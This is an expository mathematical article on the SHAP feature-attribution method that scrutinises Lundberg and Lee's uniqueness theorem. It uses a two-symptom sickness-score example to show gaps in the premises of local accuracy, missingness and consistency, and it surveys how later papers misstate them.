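# Local accuracy, missingness and consistency: the SHAP uniqueness theorem and its premises

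## Shapley values and the theorem of Lundberg and Lee

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input, and gives each feature of the input a number that measures how much it contributed to the output. For example, if a bank's model calculates the size of a loan from an applicant's debts and number of children, the attribution splits that sum between the two features.

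SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the most popular of these methods. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They took its numbers from the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. They also stated a theorem that, within a broad class of attribution methods, only the Shapley value has all three of the properties they called local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

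An attribution describes the model rather than the world, so a high value for fever in a model of illness means that fever moved the model's output. Conclusions about what fever does to patients require further assumptions about how the data arose. Sarpong and Commey (2026) draw this distinction at the start of their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

### From a prediction to a game

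Lundberg and Lee tried their method on a toy model, a "sickness score" with two features, fever and cough. The score is 0 for a patient with neither symptom, 5 for a patient with exactly one, and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, the task is to divide the prediction of 2 between the fever and the cough.

Two obvious ways of dividing the score of 2 between the symptoms fail because the shares do not sum to 2. The first is to remove each symptom in turn and note what it had added. Without the fever the score would be 5, so the fever gets −3. The cough also gets −3, and the total is −6. The second is to start from a healthy patient and add each symptom alone, which gives 5 and 5, a total of 10. The problem is older than machine learning. Economists have long considered paying people what they add to the group, and Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, points out that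 such payments generally do not sum to what the group has to share.

Shapley's rule comes from cooperative game theory, which starts with a set of players and a function v. For each subset S of the players, called a coalition, v(S) is the amount its members can obtain by working together. The empty coalition obtains nothing, so v(∅) = 0.

To turn a prediction into a game, let the features be the players. A coalition is then a set of features that count as present while the rest count as absent, and the value function f_x(S) gives the model's output when only the features in S are present. The output with no feature present, f_x(∅), is the base value. It is rarely zero in a real model, so one subtracts it:

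v(S) = f_x(S) − f_x(∅)

Van Batenburg (2025) uses this construction in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* to apply results from game theory to models. For the sickness score, the base value is 0, so v and f_x are equal. If the score started at 10 for everybody, with outputs of 10, 15, 15 and 12, the game would be the same.

Defining "absent" is harder for most models, because they cannot run with a missing input value. One can fill in a fixed reference value or average the output over values from a dataset, and different choices produce different games. This problem does not arise for the sickness score, because an absent symptom is one the patient does not have.

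### The Shapley value

The marginal contribution of a feature i to a coalition S is the change in v when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The fever's marginal contribution is 5 − 0 = 5 to the empty coalition and 2 − 5 = −3 to the coalition containing the cough. Because a feature's marginal contribution depends on which features joined before it, Shapley averaged it over every order in which the features can join one at a time.

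| Order of arrival | Fever | Cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Cough first | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The Shapley values are (1, 1). Each row adds up to the prediction because the steps, in any order, lead from the base value to the full output.

With M features there are M! orders, and many of them repeat the same comparison. Grouping the repeats gives the usual form of the Shapley value of feature i, a sum over all coalitions S that do not contain i:

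φ_i = Σ_S w(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The weight w(S) is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. In these orders, the members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining features in (M − |S| − 1)! ways after it. For two features, both weights are 1/2, and the fever gets ½ · 5 + ½ · (−3) = 1, as in the table. For three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of the other two. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so individual coalitions of different sizes can have different weights.

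Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every coalition. With M features there are 2^M coalitions, which is more than a million for twenty features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features, so most software estimates Shapley values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### Shapley's axioms

Averaging over orders sounds reasonable, but so might other rules. Shapley's case for his own was that it is the only one to satisfy a short list of requirements, or axioms. In the form that Hart gives, there are four:

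- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N), the worth of the coalition N of all players.
- Symmetry: two players with the same marginal contributions to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, a player's value in it is the sum of the player's values in those two.

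The sickness score shows how these axioms force a single answer. The game is the sum of three simpler ones: one is worth 5 whenever the fever is present, one is worth 5 whenever the cough is present, and one is worth −8 when both are. Together they give 5 for either symptom alone and 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 for the pair. In the first game the cough is a null player and gets nothing, so by efficiency the fever gets all 5. Likewise, the cough gets 5 in the second. In the third the two symptoms are interchangeable, so each gets −4. By additivity, each symptom's total is 5 − 4 = 1. Every game splits in exactly one way into pieces like these, one for each non-empty coalition, and the axioms fix how each piece is divided.

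In this example, symmetry and efficiency would have been enough to determine the values, because the two symptoms are interchangeable. They are no longer enough if cough alone gives a score of 3 instead of 5. The pieces then contribute 5, 3 and −6, and the Shapley values are 2 for the fever and 0 for the cough. The cough is still not a null player, because it adds 3 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second, and the two cancel. A Shapley value of zero therefore does not prove that a feature has no effect on the model's output.

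Shapley himself used only three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, because his efficiency axiom also covered null players. It applied to any coalition T that carries the game, meaning that players outside T never affect what a coalition obtains, and it required the values of the players in T to add up to v(T). Taking T to be the set of all players gives efficiency as above. If a null player is added to T, the larger coalition still carries the game and has the same worth, so the null player's value must be zero.

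The word "dummy" has two uses. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013), in *A Decomposition of the Space of TU-games Using Addition and Transfer Invariance*, distinguish a dummy player from a null player. Their dummy player adds exactly its stand-alone worth, v({i}), to every coalition, and the dummy axiom gives it that amount. Their null player adds nothing. If the sickness score had a third feature, headache, that always added exactly 1 point, headache would be a dummy player with value 1, but not a null player. Eye colour, which changes nothing, would be both. The dummy axiom implies the null-player axiom, since a null player is a dummy whose stand-alone worth is zero. Other writers use "dummy" for the player who adds nothing. Young (1982) does so in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, and Sarpong and Commey list "Dummy / Null Player" as one axiom.

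### The theorem of 2017

Lundberg and Lee stated their result for vectors of zeros and ones. The features in an explanation need not be the model's raw inputs. Van Batenburg uses the example of a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels. Few people want an explanation with 65,536 numbers, so one divides the image into four blocks and computes four numbers instead.

The simplified input x' is a vector with one entry per feature of the explanation, 1 if the input under study contains that feature and 0 if it does not. A mapping h_x converts such vectors into model inputs, and it maps x' to the original input x. Any other vector z' represents a coalition. In van Batenburg's example, h_x maps (0, 1, 1, 0) to the image with the second and third blocks kept and the other two painted black. The model's output for a coalition is f_x(z') = f(h_x(z')), which is the earlier value function in different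 notation. The patient with both symptoms has x' = (1, 1), and f_x(1, 0) is the score with fever alone, 5. A patient with only a fever would have x' = (1, 0).

The theorem concerns additive feature attribution methods, those whose explanation is a constant plus one number for each feature present. For a given mapping h_x, Lundberg and Lee claimed, only one such method has all of these properties, and its numbers are the Shapley values:

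- Local accuracy: the base value and the attributions add up to the prediction. For the patient with both symptoms, 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.
- Missingness: a feature marked 0 in x' gets attribution 0. For the patient with only a fever, the cough gets 0.
- Consistency: if a feature's marginal contributions are at least as large in one model as in another, whatever the other features are doing, then its attribution in the first model is at least as large too.

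The theorem applies "for a given mapping", so it determines how to divide a game's total value among the features after somebody has chosen the game. It does not specify how to represent an absent feature.

Lundberg and Lee based their proof on a result by Young, who had shown that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with a property called strong monotonicity, the game-theoretic form of consistency. Readers have since tended to match the three properties (local accuracy, missingness and consistency) with axioms for games.

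| Property of an attribution | Intended counterpart in game theory |
|---|---|
| Local accuracy | Efficiency |
| Missingness | Null-player (or dummy) axiom |
| Consistency | Young's strong monotonicity |

The first row is standard and appears in those words in, for example, the slides of the Munich course Interpretable Machine Learning. Van Batenburg proves the first and third rows after slightly tightening the definition of consistency. The second row is wrong, though it appears in teaching material such as *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*, where the entry reads "Dummy (missingness)". Missingness concerns a feature that the input does not contain, whereas the null-player axiom concerns a feature that is present and takes part in the game but makes no difference. If the patient's record includes eye colour, then eye colour has a 1 in x', and missingness does not limit the credit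 it may receive. Lundberg and Lee gave missingness a different role in 2017, writing that they needed it to adapt the game-theoretic proofs to the additive class.

The table has no row for symmetry, although both Shapley and Young assumed it. Lundberg and Lee claimed that it was redundant in their setting, but van Batenburg gives a counterexample.

### Why the theorem matters

Most of the attribution methods that compete with SHAP also produce plausible numbers, and nobody has a correct list to check them against. Uniqueness seems to offer a way to choose. If any explanation should have the three properties, and only one method has them, then that is the method to use. As van Batenburg remarks, a user can then accept the method because of its axioms, without studying its formula. Lundberg and Lee argued that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, and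 that the theorem is "a strong incentive" for every additive method to adopt Shapley values.

This has been the usual argument for SHAP ever since. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) used it against the Saabas method, which satisfies local accuracy and missingness but not consistency. Until then, the Saabas method had been the only way to attribute individual predictions of tree-based models. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) again presented Shapley values as the only explanations with several desirable properties. By van Batenburg's count, the 2017 paper had more than 29,000 citations by October 2025, and researchers still repeat the claim in its original form. Sarpong and Commey restate the theorem without symmetry, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) names the same three properties as sufficient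 for uniqueness. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) distinguishes SHAP from heuristic techniques by its axioms.

Some appeals to uniqueness, however, rest on a different theorem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also describes Shapley values as the only attribution method with certain properties, but it lists efficiency, symmetry, "uninformativeness" (the null-player axiom under another name) and additivity. This is Shapley's 1953 result, whose premises include symmetry but not consistency, so a gap in the 2017 list of premises does not affect it.

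## Local accuracy and the base value

Local accuracy ties an explanation to the prediction it is meant to explain. An additive explanation is a small model in its own right, g(z') = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i z'_i, which gives a number for every coalition z'. Lundberg and Lee required this small model to be right for one coalition only, the simplified input x' itself:

f(x) = g(x') = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i x'_i

With attributions of 1 and 1, the Shapley explanation matches the model's sickness score when both symptoms are present. Local accuracy still allows the explanation to be wrong for fever alone, where it gives g(1, 0) = 1 and the model gives 5.

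The factor x'_i drops any feature missing from the input. For a patient with only a fever, the equation is 5 = φ_0 + φ_fever, which allows any value for the cough's attribution. Missingness sets that value to 0.

The property turns into efficiency in two steps. If the input contains every feature, each x'_i is 1 and the factors disappear. If φ_0 is the base value f_x(∅), subtracting it from both sides leaves

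Σ_i φ_i = f(x) − f_x(∅) = v(N)

Van Batenburg also proves the equivalence for inputs that lack some features, if the explanation satisfies missingness and depends on the model only through its game. The second step needs the premise φ_0 = f_x(∅), which is not part of the property as Lundberg and Lee printed it.

### An explanation that explains nothing

In the 2017 definition of the additive class, φ_0 is simply a constant, and none of the three properties restricts it. One can therefore set φ_0 = f(x) and give every feature an attribution of 0. For the sickness score this explanation reads 2 = 2 + 0 + 0, and it passes all three tests:

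- Local accuracy: the constant alone equals the prediction, for every model and every input.
- Missingness: all attributions are 0, including those of features marked 0 in x'.
- Consistency: whichever two models one compares, the attributions are 0 and 0, so neither is smaller than the other.

According to the theorem, only one explanation has these properties, so the trivial explanation is a counterexample to its literal wording. There are other counterexamples. Removing each symptom in turn gave scores of −3 and −3, which are locally accurate if φ_0 = 8. Adding each symptom alone gave 5 and 5, which are locally accurate if φ_0 = −8. Both rules are consistent, since each score is a single marginal contribution. Any attributions satisfy local accuracy if φ_0 is chosen afterwards as f(x) minus their sum.

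This problem does not arise in game theory, where efficiency has no constant term and v(∅) = 0, so the players' values must sum to v(N). A rule that gave every player zero would violate efficiency for the sickness score, where v(N) is 2. In course slides, Lee (2022) extends efficiency to games where v(∅) is not zero by requiring the credits to sum to v(D) − v(∅), where D is the set of all players.

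### Where Lundberg and Lee fixed the constant

Lundberg and Lee clearly meant φ_0 to be the base value, as they say in a remark after the second theorem of their 2017 paper. That theorem shows how to compute Shapley values by weighted regression. The regression fits g to the model's outputs for all coalitions, with infinite weight on the empty and full coalitions, so it must fit those two exactly. An exact fit for the full coalition is local accuracy, and an exact fit for the empty one gives φ_0 = f_x(∅). But this is a fact about one way of computing the values, stated after the uniqueness theorem, so it can't serve as a premise of that theorem.

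The gap predates the 2017 paper. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) called the property efficiency and wrote it as f(x) = Σ φ_i, with the sum starting at i = 0, which includes the constant among the attributions. The same remark about infinite weights also appears later in that paper.

One formula in the 2017 paper uses the wrong constant. For a linear model f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the attributions as w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), where E[x_i] is the feature's average, and set φ_0 = b. Suppose f(x) = 2x + 3, the average of x is 4, and the input is x = 5. The prediction is 13, but φ_0 and the attribution add up to 3 + 2 · (5 − 4) = 5. The correct constant is the model's average output, 11, which gives 11 + 2 = 13. The printed formula is correct only when the weighted feature averages, w_i E[x_i],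 sum to zero.

The later work on tree-based models put the constant into the property itself. *Explainable AI for Trees* and its journal version, by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, have

f(x) = φ_0(f) + Σ_i φ_i(f, x), where φ_0(f) = E[f(z)] = f_x(∅)

Here E[f(z)] is the model's average output over the background data, so the constant depends on the model but not on the patient. Van Batenburg also includes φ_0 = f_x(∅) in the property. This condition excludes the trivial explanation whenever the prediction differs from the base value. It also excludes attributions of −3 and −3 for the sickness score, though uniqueness still requires symmetry. The tree paper gives "additivity" as the game-theoretic name for local accuracy, which is unfortunate because Shapley's additivity axiom is a different requirement, about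 sums of games.

### The same prediction from different starting points

Setting φ_0 to f_x(∅) does not determine the value of f_x(∅). The attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the base value, so they change when the base value does. The sickness score of 2 can be compared with the score of a healthy patient, the average over a population in which all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, or the score of a patient who only has a cough. With the population average, the base value is (0 + 5 + 5 + 2)/4 = 3. If only fever is known, averaging over cough in the same way gives (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5.

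| Starting point | Base value | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average patient | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Patient with a cough | 5 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

All three rows are locally accurate Shapley values. The fever raises the score in the first row and lowers it in the other two. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, x_1 · x_2. At (1, 1) the attributions are ½ and ½ if the reference input is (0, 0), and 0 and 1 if it is (1, 0). They regard neither answer as an error, because the two come from different comparisons. For this reason, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines completeness, another name for local accuracy, relative to a stated baseline, and an explanation should include the base value along with the attributions.

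### What the property buys

Local accuracy puts the attributions in the same units as the model's output. The journal version of the tree paper illustrates this with a mortality risk score of 4 for a patient described by age, body mass index, blood pressure and sex. The four attributions are 3, 2.5, 0.5 and −2. They add up to the score, and the largest accounts for three points of it.

Because attributions share a unit, one can also add them in groups. For a kidney disease model with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues split each patient's predicted log odds into the contributions of blood creatinine, a urine protein measurement, and the other 331 features combined.

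They applied the same decomposition to a model's errors. They trained a model on one year of hospital procedure data, ran it on the next three years, and deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not visible in the model's total error, but when they divided the error among the features, the share assigned to the room 6 feature changed abruptly.

The base value and the attributions are in the units of the model output being explained. Many medical models, including the one for kidney disease, produce log odds rather than probabilities. Suppose that the base value is 0 in log odds, a probability of 50%, and that two features contribute 1 each. The sum is 2, a probability of about 88%. The first feature added raises the probability by 23 points and the second by 15, although their attributions are equal. The attributions add up exactly in log odds,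 but one cannot convert them individually into percentage points.

### What it costs

In a linear model with independent features, each feature makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so the contributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the base value, as local accuracy requires. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) observes that this axiom, also called completeness or summation-to-delta, fits the way coefficients behave in such models. When features interact, a feature's marginal contribution can depend on the coalition, so local accuracy no longer follows as directly.

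In the sickness score, the joint effect of the two symptoms is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8, and it arises only when both are present. An explanation with one number per symptom can't list this effect separately, so to satisfy local accuracy it must divide the −8 between them. Shapley values assign −4 to each, which gives 1 and 1. Assigning all of it to the cough gives 5 and −3, which also satisfies local accuracy, as would 100 and −98, because each pair sums to 2.

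The result can be a number that matches no change in the model's output. A fever changes the score by 5 or −3, but never by the 1 attributed to it. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per feature mixes the feature's own effect with its interactions, and they propose a matrix instead. For the sickness score, the matrix has 5 and 5 on the diagonal for the separate effects, and −4 in each of the other two cells for the interaction. The entries still sum to 2.

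### Methods whose numbers do not add up

Many popular methods do not aim at local accuracy. The simplest, occlusion, removes one feature at a time, which for images usually means covering one patch after another and recording how much the output falls. Sarpong and Commey point out that occlusion uses only one marginal contribution per feature, its contribution to the coalition of all the other features. For the sickness score, occlusion gives −3 and −3, which do not sum to 2.

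Several other methods also lack local accuracy. Saliency maps use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in each input. RISE covers random parts of an image and credits each part with the average output when it was visible. If each symptom is shown or hidden with equal probability, RISE gives the fever (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 and the cough the same, a total of 7. LIME has the additive form, but its explanation generally does not match the prediction exactly. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight, and its total can also be wrong. If a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, the Banzhaf value of each feature is ¼, which leaves a quarter of the output unassigned, while the Shapley value of each is ⅓.

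Whether this is a fault depends on what a user expects from the numbers. Suppose either symptom alone gave a score of 5 and both together also gave 5. Removing one symptom at a time would give each an attribution of 0, and a user who read these as a breakdown of the prediction would conclude that neither symptom mattered. Gradients can also mislead. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1. The gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant in a saliency analysis even though it is responsible for the entire output. Local accuracy prevents both mistakes, because some feature must receive credit whenever the prediction differs from the base value.

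Local accuracy is a weak safeguard because any method can satisfy it by dividing the shortfall among the features. The removal scores in the sickness score example sum to 8 less than required, and adding 4 to each gives 1 and 1. Dividing the shortfall equally always produces the Shapley values when there are two features, but generally does not when there are three or more, even though the sums are still correct.

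Methods that ignore the total can also be useful. The −3 correctly measures what the fever adds to the score given that the patient has a cough. The Shapley value of 1 does not measure this, and its positive sign may mislead. A doctor who sees a positive attribution for fever might expect the score to fall once the fever is gone, but it rises from 2 to 5.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind for models with continuous inputs. They considered methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. They showed that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, SHAP's output cannot guarantee better than random guessing about, for example, whether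 raising a feature slightly from its present value would raise the prediction. Two models can behave in opposite ways near the input and still have identical attributions, because differences between them around the baseline, far from the input, can offset the differences near it.

The proof uses linearity and the distant baseline as well as completeness, so it does not show that completeness alone causes the failure. It is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in a family of polynomial models and on eight standard datasets. They give examples of the misreading in practice, including a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured outcome, which does not follow.

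Comparisons between methods can contain the same confusion. When Lundberg and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on fifteen measures, MAPLE tended to do badly. They noted that this was because MAPLE estimates a local gradient, while the measures test the effect of hiding a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about particular changes by running the model repeatedly on the changed inputs. One run without the fever is enough to show how curing it would change the sickness score.

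## Missingness and the null-player axiom

Local accuracy leaves the attribution of an absent feature free. Lundberg and Lee set it to zero with their second property, missingness:

x'_i = 0 ⟹ φ_i = 0

The condition applies only to x', the simplified input for the prediction being explained, and not to the vectors z' that represent other coalitions. Every feature is absent from some coalition, so applying the condition to all z' would force every attribution to zero. The slides of the Munich course Interpretable Machine Learning use z'_j = 0 on the left-hand side, where z' must be read as the explained input.

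For a patient with both symptoms, x' = (1, 1). No entry is zero, so missingness holds whatever the attributions are. In most uses of SHAP on tabular data, every entry of x' is likewise 1. If a loan applicant has no children, the feature "number of children" has the value 0, but its entry in x' is 1 because the model has received a value for it.

*Explainable AI for Trees* calls missingness "a trivial property satisfied by all previous explanation methods". Lundberg and Lee had written in 2017 that every method they compared satisfied it.

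### Why the theorem needs it

In a discussion on SHAP's GitHub page, Lundberg called missingness a "minor book-keeping property". It is minor, but uniqueness fails without it whenever x' contains a zero. For the patient with only a fever, x' = (1, 0), and a rule could give the fever what it adds on its own, here 5 points, and give the cough 7 points under every model. The explanation is locally accurate, since 0 + 5 · 1 + 7 · 0 = 5. The rule is also consistent, because the fever's attribution is a single marginal contribution and the cough's never changes. Of the three properties, only missingness excludes this rule, because it requires the cough's attribution to be 0.

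Game theory does not have this problem, because its list of players includes only those who take part, and efficiency sums over all of them. Lundberg and Lee therefore needed missingness to adapt the game-theoretic proofs. Van Batenburg makes the adaptation by building a game whose only players are the features present in x'. Local accuracy involves all the features of the explanation, but missingness removes the absent ones from the sum, leaving the efficiency condition for the smaller game.

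*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment on the 2017 theorem, applies the same reduction to the model. It fixes the absent inputs as missing and defines a smaller model that takes only the remaining inputs. Explaining this smaller model is an equivalent problem in which every entry of x' is 1. The comment then drops missingness from the theorem as redundant.

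The Shapley formula also has to leave out absent features. The 2017 formula sums over coalitions of present features but counts the absent ones in M, the number of features used in its weights. Van Batenburg tests it on an input with three features, two of them present. The model's output is 0 with neither of these two, 1 with either alone and 2 with both. The printed formula gives each an attribution of ½, because the weights for each feature sum to ½ instead of 1. The attributions therefore add up to 1, although the prediction is 2. With M = 2, the usual Shapley weights give each present feature an attribution of 1, for the correct total of 2.

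### Features that are present but change nothing

The null-player axiom requires zero attribution for any feature whose marginal contributions are all zero, whether its entry in x' is 0 or 1. An explanation can satisfy missingness but violate the null-player axiom, or the reverse, as two rules for the sickness score show.

| Input | Attributions | Missingness | Null-player axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
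| Fever, cough and eye colour, all present | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | Satisfied | Violated |
| Fever present, cough absent | 5, 1 | Violated | Satisfied |

Both explanations are locally accurate. In the top row, the rule divides the score of 2 equally among the features present, so eye colour gets ⅔ although it has no effect. In the bottom row, the fever gets the whole score of 5. The cough gets 1, the average of its two possible marginal contributions (5 and −3), even though the patient has no cough. This rule would give zero to a symptom that never changed the score, as the null-player axiom requires, but the cough does change it.

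Consistency excludes the equal division in the top row, because eye colour contributes nothing in any version of the model and its attribution should therefore not change when the score does. But the three properties of 2017 do not imply the null-player axiom, since a rule can satisfy all of them and still add 1 to one feature's Shapley value and subtract 1 from another's in every model. Reading missingness as the null-player axiom therefore adds a premise to the theorem.

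### Three readings in print

This misreading is common in research papers as well as in teaching material such as *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, first give the property as Lundberg and Lee printed it, then offer an "equivalent form" that they find clearer, in which a feature gets zero if adding it never changes the output. This second form is the null-player axiom, and it is not equivalent to the first. They define a feature as present when it has the value found in the input under study, so every entry is 1 for that input. The original condition therefore never applies, while the null-player axiom applies to every feature without an effect.

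In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) call the null-player axiom "missingness". The wrong name doesn't affect their mathematics, because they list the axiom with efficiency, symmetry and linearity. These four are Shapley's axioms, and together they uniquely determine the Shapley value.

Sarpong and Commey give a third version, in which φ_i = 0 for any feature with x_i = x'_i. The notation is easy to misread because their x' is the baseline, the reference input that supplies values for absent features, not a vector of zeros and ones. Under their condition, a feature gets no credit if its value equals the baseline value. They list the null-player axiom separately.

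The relationship between the three conditions depends on what a 1 means in the mapping h_x. For the patient with only a fever, the vector (1, 1) could mean adding a cough, which gives a score of 2, or keeping the original entry of "no cough", which gives 5. The 2017 definition permits both meanings, since it requires only that h_x map x' to the original input. Lundberg and Lee use the second when they describe DeepLIFT, where 1 stands for a feature's original value and 0 for its reference value.

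Suppose that 1 means the original value and 0 a single fixed baseline value. A feature with a 0 in x' must then already have the baseline value, because h_x maps x' to the original input. Switching the feature between 0 and 1 changes nothing, so it is also a null player. In this setting, the null-player axiom is the strongest of the three requirements. It implies Sarpong and Commey's version, which implies the 2017 version.

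Neither implication can be reversed. If the patient has blue eyes, the baseline patient has brown eyes and the model ignores eye colour, then eye colour is a null player even though its value differs from the baseline. If a loan applicant has exactly the baseline amount of debt, one would normally still enter a 1 for debt in x', so Sarpong and Commey's condition applies to debt but the 2017 condition does not.

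The coding can be arbitrary for images. Van Batenburg's mapping paints absent blocks black, so if a block is already black in the original picture, coding it as 0 or 1 produces the same picture. Missingness applies only if the block is coded 0, but its Shapley value is zero either way. Van Batenburg excludes this case by requiring h_x to map different vectors to different inputs.

If 1 means adding the feature, missingness and the null-player axiom are no longer linked. The cough is then absent from x', so missingness applies to it, but the null-player axiom does not because the cough has nonzero marginal contributions of 5 and −3.

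Averaging outputs over a dataset can also give a nonzero attribution to a feature at its average value. Suppose a model with one input computes f(x) = x², and the dataset contains −1 and 1 equally often, so the average input is 0. For the input x = 0, the prediction is 0 and the average output is 1, so local accuracy requires an attribution of −1. If the average input is used as a single reference input instead, the base value is f(0) = 0 and the attribution is 0. Sarpong and Commey's condition is therefore safe only with a single reference input.

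A null player is also not quite the same as an input that the model ignores, for which Michiels and colleagues reserve the name "dummy". If the value function averages over correlated inputs, an ignored input can change that average and so receive credit.

### Missing measurements

The word "missingness" also suggests gaps in the data, and some explanations of the property encourage that reading. Van Batenburg illustrates it with a failed measurement, and the Interpretable Machine Learning slides describe a missing feature as one whose value was imputed (filled in by estimation). Neither description matches how data with gaps usually reach a model.

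Suppose a patient has a fever and nobody recorded whether they had a cough. The sickness model needs a value for cough, so we have to impute one. If we impute "cough", the prediction is 2, and the fever and the cough get 1 each compared with a healthy patient. If we impute "no cough", the prediction is 5 and the fever gets all of it. The model treats the imputed value like any other, so its entry in x' is 1, and the missingness axiom allows the unobserved cough to receive credit. The attributions therefore depend on the imputation method. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of this choice on SHAP experimentally.

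Some models accept missing values, and a zero in x' can then stand for a missing measurement. Missingness still restricts the explanation, not the model. Suppose a hospital's model has learned that patients are usually healthier if no doctor ordered a blood test for them. The missing test lowers the predicted risk, but missingness requires its attribution to be 0. Because the test is missing in every coalition, its effect is included in the base value and the other features' contributions. An attribution of 0 therefore doesn't show that the missing test was unimportant to the prediction.

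### Words that are not in the text

Missingness applies to text when the features are the words of a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words and a film review uses 100 of them, x' has 100 ones and 9,900 zeros. Missingness sets the attributions of the 9,900 absent words to zero, so the explanation concerns only words that appear in the review.

Lundberg and Lee's account of LIME describes a word-count mapping in which a 1 restores a word's original count and a 0 sets the count to zero. For a word that does not occur, both values give a count of zero, so the word is a null player and its Shapley value is zero even without requiring missingness. Missingness matters more for a rule that assigns numbers to absent words in some other way, since local accuracy would not rule out those numbers.

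A drawback of missingness is that an explanation cannot give credit to a feature's absence. If the patient with only a fever also had a cough, the score would be 2 instead of 5. The lack of a cough therefore raises the score by 3 points, but the cough's entry in x' is 0, so it receives no credit and the fever receives all 5 points.

An absence can receive credit only if it is coded as a finding. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* codes one this way in an example with invented probabilities of COVID-19 infection. An analyst starts from a probability of 0.10 and learns that a health-care worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has a positive swab test, which raises the probability to 0.98. "No dry cough" is information the analyst has received, so its entry is 1. On its own it lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.05, and once the other two findings are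 known it lowers it from 0.99 to 0.98. Its Shapley value is about −0.03, while the fever gets 0.07 and the swab 0.84. The analyst chooses between "cough, absent" and "no cough, observed" when defining the features, and none of the three properties determines that choice.

### A conflict with symmetry

Adding symmetry to the premises creates a further difficulty with absent features. The 2017 supplement does not specify which features the symmetry condition compares. Van Batenburg first takes it to cover all features, present or absent, because the printed consistency condition covers all coalitions. Lemma 20 of Van Batenburg's thesis states that, under this reading, no explanation satisfies local accuracy, symmetry and missingness together.

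The proof needs only two features. Let x' = (1, 0), and let the model's output be 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 2 with both. The prediction is the output with the first feature alone, which is 1. The three properties then make incompatible demands:

- Missingness requires φ_2 = 0, because the second feature is absent.
- Symmetry requires φ_1 = φ_2, because the two features make the same marginal contributions. Hence φ_1 = 0.
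- Local accuracy requires φ_0 + φ_1 = 1. The base value φ_0 is 0, so φ_1 = 1.

The sickness score produces the same conflict for a patient with only a fever. The cough gets 0 because it is absent, and the fever gets 0 because it is interchangeable with the cough, so neither attribution accounts for the score of 5.

The argument relies on the stricter form of local accuracy, in which φ_0 equals f_x(∅). If φ_0 were free, setting it to 1 would satisfy all three requirements. The argument also relies on a mapping that can switch an absent feature on. If setting a feature to 1 only restored its original value, the second feature alone would give an output of 0 instead of 1, and the two features would no longer be symmetric.

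Van Batenburg resolves the conflict by restricting symmetry to features present in x' and to coalitions of those features. In the two-feature case, only one feature is present, so there is no pair for symmetry to constrain, and the attributions are 1 and 0. When every feature is present, as in most tabular data, the restricted and unrestricted conditions are identical.

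## Consistency and Young's strong monotonicity

Local accuracy and missingness each apply to a single model, while consistency compares two. If every marginal contribution of a feature is at least as large in the second model as in the first, the feature's attribution must also be at least as large.

### The same condition in two notations

Lundberg and Lee write z' \ i for the vector z' with its i-th entry set to 0. An explanation is consistent if, for any two models f and f', the inequality

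f'_x(z') − f'_x(z' \ i) ≥ f_x(z') − f_x(z' \ i) for all z' in {0,1}^M

implies φ_i(f', x) ≥ φ_i(f, x).

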